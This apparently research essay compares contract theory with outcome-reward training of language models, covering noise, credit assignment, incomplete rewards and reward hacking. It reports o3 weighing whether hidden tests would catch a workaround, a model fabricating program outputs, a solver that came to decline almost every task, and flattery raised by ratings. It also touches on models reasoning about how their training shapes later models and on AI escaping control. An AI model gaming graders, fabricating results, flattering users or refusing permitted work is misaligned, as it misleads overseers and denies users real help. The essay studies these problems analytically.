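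In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment online with almost 700 people. Each person in their version saw only one ending, which made it harder to notice the comparison and correct for it. The effect was considerably larger than in the original experiment.

These participants had no money at stake and never met the surgeon. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, tested whether the bias persists when one person can reward or punish another. An agent's effort and chance determined the result, and the principal could see exactly how hard the agent had tried. Principals still treated unlucky agents worse than lucky ones who had made the same effort.

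Two possible remedies failed. Principals did not avoid learning about the agent's luck when they had the option. Independent judges with no stake in the result were as biased as the principals, so disappointment over lost money cannot be the whole explanation. Brownback and Kuhn's evidence suggests that luck changes what people believe about the agent, leading them to assume that someone who succeeded tried harder.

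Professional evaluators make the same kind of error. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied football shots that hit the goalpost. Whether such a shot goes in is close to random, so the players who scored were no better on average than those who missed from similar positions. Yet journalists rated the scorers higher, and managers gave them more playing time afterwards.

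The principals in Brownback and Kuhn's study had a perfect measure of effort, but they also looked at the result, which added noise to their pay decisions. A rule that fixed pay in advance according to effort would have prevented this, whereas better measurement would not.

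## Where the comparison between pay and training holds

An employer who pays for results and a developer who rewards right answers both rely on a measure that reveals little about how the result came about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reasons contracts and rewards are incomplete. Nobody drafting a contract or designing a reward can think of every situation. Contracts also omit what a court could not verify, just as rewards omit what developers don't know how to teach. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore treat faulty rewards as normal and as something to design around.

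Their comparison is mainly about the measure. Noise and credit reveal larger differences:

| | Pay | Training on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the reward | The employer, in a contract that the worker can refuse | The developer, usually through an answer checker or a grading model |
| What is unobserved | The worker's effort, and often which task needs it most | The effect of each token on the expected reward |
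| Where noise enters | Luck between the work and the result | Random choice of later tokens, grading errors and, for agents, outside events |
| Who assigns credit | Mostly the worker, who remembers what they did | The training algorithm |
| What a bad measure does | Draws effort towards what it counts and invites manipulation | Reinforces whatever raises the score, along with traits that accompany it |

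### Choosing in advance and reinforcing afterwards

A worker reads the contract and then decides how hard to work. In the standard economic model, effort depends on the promised share of the result, not on pay already received. In training, the language model writes a response first, and the algorithm then uses the response's score to change the model.

Accidental pairings between a trait and success matter more in training than in pay. A salesperson who wins a large order while wearing a green tie knows that the contract pays only for orders. A training update does not separate what earned the reward from what happened to accompany it, so a trait that regularly accompanies success can become more common without anyone choosing it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures cause such changes.

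Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, uses this difference to argue against treating reward as something a model wants. If a developer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the habits of recognizing rubbish and picking it up, but it need not give the robot any interest in the reward itself. Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is always the only red object, a model that heads for red objects scores as well as one that heads for the goal.

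Turner's objection is right about the mechanism, but economic predictions can still hold if a learner ends up behaving as a calculating agent would. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024) studies workers who follow simple learning rules instead of reasoning strategically. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) shows how close such a learner comes to the best response when the principal's policy stays fixed. If the learner earns 100 points less over 10,000 rounds than the best available rule would have, it falls short of the best response by an average of 0.01 points per round.

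Outcome-only training doesn't always come that close. Some runs in the hint experiment stayed at about half the available reward. A worker who had read the contract and could work out what paid best would not have got stuck there. Economic theory is therefore a better guide to what a reward favours than to where a particular training run will end.

Some models show a form of foresight. Language models have read about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning begins, a case that Turner's essay did not analyse. OpenAI's study of o3 found that the model reasoned more about grading as training went on. When given an impossible programming task, for instance, it considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe a model that occasionally considers, unprompted, how training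 on its actions will affect later models. Their best guess is that this grew out of reasoning about rewards and grading. Such models resemble the worker more closely, but the training algorithm still updates them only after they act. If thinking about the grader raises the score, training makes such thinking more common, whatever the model's motive.

Contract theory applies more directly when a prompt states the contract's terms. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which models' choices changed with the contract and with what others could observe. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should measure this response instead of assuming it, because a contract is an incentive only if the model's policy can act on it. But these studies concern how a trained model responds to terms in its prompt, so they provide little evidence about how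 training changes a model when the reward is never part of its input.

### Noise costs samples, not wages

The formula for the best share of an uncertain result, $1/(1+rcs)$, does not carry over to training. The share falls as noise increases only because workers dislike risk. Without that aversion, $r=0$ and the share is 1 at every level of noise. In ordinary training, the developer also doesn't have to offer terms good enough for the model to accept, although *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a reward as part of a contract that the model implicitly accepts or rejects.

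Even that share has no clear counterpart. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0 and 0.1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. The size of the reward matters only relative to something else, such as a length penalty added to it.

Noise in the grading increases the computation a developer needs. If a grader randomly passes 40% of wrong answers and fails 40% of right ones, the average difference in score between right and wrong answers shrinks to a fifth. When the policy is right half the time, individual scores still vary about as much as they would without the noise, so the developer needs about 25 times as many responses to compare two methods with the same precision. Noise can also do lasting damage if lucky early scores narrow the range of responses the policy tries.

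Developers can replace frequent checks with severe penalties only up to a point. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economics of crime to a pair of models, a solver that answers and an auditor that decides whether to check. The paper uses "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, so its analysis does not require the models to have foresight. If a bad answer has an advantage of 1 when nobody checks it, the penalty times the chance of a check must exceed 1 to discourage it. Checking half the answers therefore requires a penalty above 2, and checking 1% requires one above 100.

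Rare, severe penalties expose careful workers to the risk of mistaken punishment, for which they would want compensation, and they make a model's training signal noisier. At the break-even penalty, the penalty on a bad answer has a variance of $(1-q)/q$, where $q$ is the chance of a check. The variance is 1 when the auditor checks half the answers and 99 when it checks 1%. If checks are rare and the batch is small, all the bad answers may go unchecked, and the update then reinforces them.

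### Finding out what mattered

Workers usually know what they did and often have some idea why it worked, although the New York pupils who were paid for their test scores did not know how to raise them. In the standard theory of pay, the employer cannot see what the worker does. A developer can see every token that a model wrote, but the training algorithm must infer which tokens affected the outcome.

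Extra information is valuable in training for a different reason than in employment. Harris and Raviv found that an employer gains nothing by monitoring a worker who doesn't mind risk. Training involves no aversion to risk either, yet the more accurate critic of Manvi and colleagues led to much better results at $\lambda=0$, because it helped the algorithm reinforce the right steps. The informativeness principle therefore applies to training in a modified form, in which a further signal can help if it adds to what can already be learned from the outcome about which behaviour to reinforce.

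Agarwal and colleagues used further signals in a coding experiment. A reward based only on the solver's outcome is the same whether the auditor caught an error or missed it. Their method rewards the two cases differently and adjusts the rewards during training. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reduced coding hallucinations by up to 52% compared with the best baselines. On a separate programming benchmark, it reduced them by 32% compared with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone, it came to decline almost every task, a problem the full method avoided. Since the method combines an auditor, more detailed rewards and continual adjustment, these results don't show how much the extra information contributed.

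Assigning credit to tokens is easier in one respect than paying a team. Splitting pay weakens each worker's incentive and gives them reason to free-ride, but tokens don't choose how much effort to make, and the algorithm doesn't have to divide a fixed sum among them. Uniform credit gives every token the full advantage, so it does not weaken the average update toward a useful token.

A trainer can measure a step's effect by restarting a response from just before and just after it and comparing the success rates. An employer cannot replay a working day with one decision changed, and the different days or workers an employer can compare usually differ in other ways too. Restarts lose some of this advantage when an agent acts outside a simulation, because a trainer cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Restarts also measure only the effect on the score, so flattery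 will count as helpful if it raises a user's rating.

### What an incomplete measure does

Of everything in the theory of pay, distortion carries over most fully to training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car. A developer can easily reward a fast trip without crashes or speeding, but rewarding the car for making room for other drivers is hard. A weaker reward for fast trips may therefore improve the car's driving overall. This argument for weak rewards comes from the multitask model and does not depend on risk.

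They also point out that law, custom and conscience add terms to a human contract that nobody wrote down, while a reward has no such additions. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path, but a person whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around it. Language models learn a great deal about such customs from text, but an outcome reward doesn't ensure that they keep following them. In the experiment that rewarded the word "python", the model began to make up the output of programs once a wrong answer no longer lowered its score.

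*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much harm an incomplete reward can do. In its example, the designer of a content recommendation system values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but rewards the system only for the first two. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100.

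Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, which earn it reward, the total rises to 20 when all four reach 5. If it continues until diversity and well-being fall to zero, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the total drops to 14.1, lower than at the start.

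In the general theorem, the loss can be arbitrarily large. The theorem assumes that the system optimizes a fixed reward as far as it can, that trade-offs eventually become harmful in every direction, and that something outside the reward can fall far enough. A training run that stops early may avoid the loss, so early improvement is not evidence against the theorem. The model contains no noise, so more samples would not solve the problem.

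Holding the unrewarded attributes constant prevents the loss, but this is hard when nobody can list them all. The principal can also keep revising the reward to cover whatever currently matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to improvement if the system wastes no resources and changes slowly enough for the principal to react.

More recent work tries to make contract theory practical. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the language model as the agent in an optimization problem and calls the earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mostly conceptual. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model and propose an index for predicting which qualities of a response will suffer:

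$$D_i=h\,\frac{r_i}{w_i}+(1-h)$$

Here $w_i$ is the value of quality $i$ to the developer, $r_i$ is its weight in the reward, and $h$ is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the model's behaviour. If $h=0.5$, the index is 1.5 for a quality with twice its proper weight, 0.75 for one with half its proper weight, and 0.5 for one that the reward omits. Wang and Huang use the index to explain flattery and needlessly long answers, which an evaluation may overweight.

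The index is useful for comparing qualities, but its exact predictions are less reliable. Wang and Huang conclude that a model puts too much effort into any rewarded quality with an index above 1. But if total effort is fixed, the threshold depends on the other qualities, so a quality with an index of 1.1 can lose effort if another has an index of 2.

Measuring $h$ in a trained model is also difficult. Wang and Huang suggest comparing behaviour with and without evaluation. That would work for a worker who slows down when the inspector leaves, but a habit learned in training can persist where no reward applies, as the goblins did outside the Nerdy setting. The comparison could then give a value near zero even for a badly distorted model.

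Wang and Huang also argue that a single score leaves almost all qualities uncontrolled because it provides only one dimension of feedback. But in Baker's geometry, a single score causes no distortion if it weights everything as the principal does. Their warning about agents is more convincing. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, so developers who can check only a few interactions per tool will cover a shrinking share of what can go wrong as tools are added. Wang and Huang leave experimental tests of these predictions to future work.

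### Knowing which steps are good

Step rewards depend on the supervisor's knowledge, just as input pay does. Input pay worked in Karnataka, where guidelines described good maternity care, but in Dallas it may have rewarded the wrong input for pupils in bilingual classes. A developer who rewards steps for matching a reference solution similarly risks rewarding the wrong steps.

The argument for paying for results needs more adjustment before it applies to training. Output pay gives the manager in Prendergast's example a reason to use knowledge the manager already has, but a policy may not have learned a good method when training starts. An outcome reward can reinforce a method the supervisor doesn't know, but only once the policy happens to produce it. Until then, the developer needs another source of good methods, such as worked solutions.

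### How far the economic predictions reach

Some writers have used contract theory to predict what much more capable AI systems would do. Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argues that fears of such systems escaping human control do not fit the large economic literature on agency failures. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, reply that this literature offers little evidence either way, because its conclusions often depend on the details of a particular model and most of its models assume that someone can enforce the contract. They also found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), by contrast, argues that contract theory is well suited to studying AI models that secretly pursue their own goals.

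Carlier and Davidson also note that the vast majority of these models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. For outcome-only training, this is probably the most serious limitation. The homeowner in the multitask model knows that the contractor can neglect care, so the homeowner can avoid paying a bonus for speed. OpenAI did not foresee that a reward for a playful style would favour mentions of goblins. Contract theory gives good reason to expect that a language model will neglect valuable things that compete with what the reward measures, and that more data from the same measure won't fix this. But it can't be used to predict which habits will happen to accompany success, because these depend on what the language model already tends to write.
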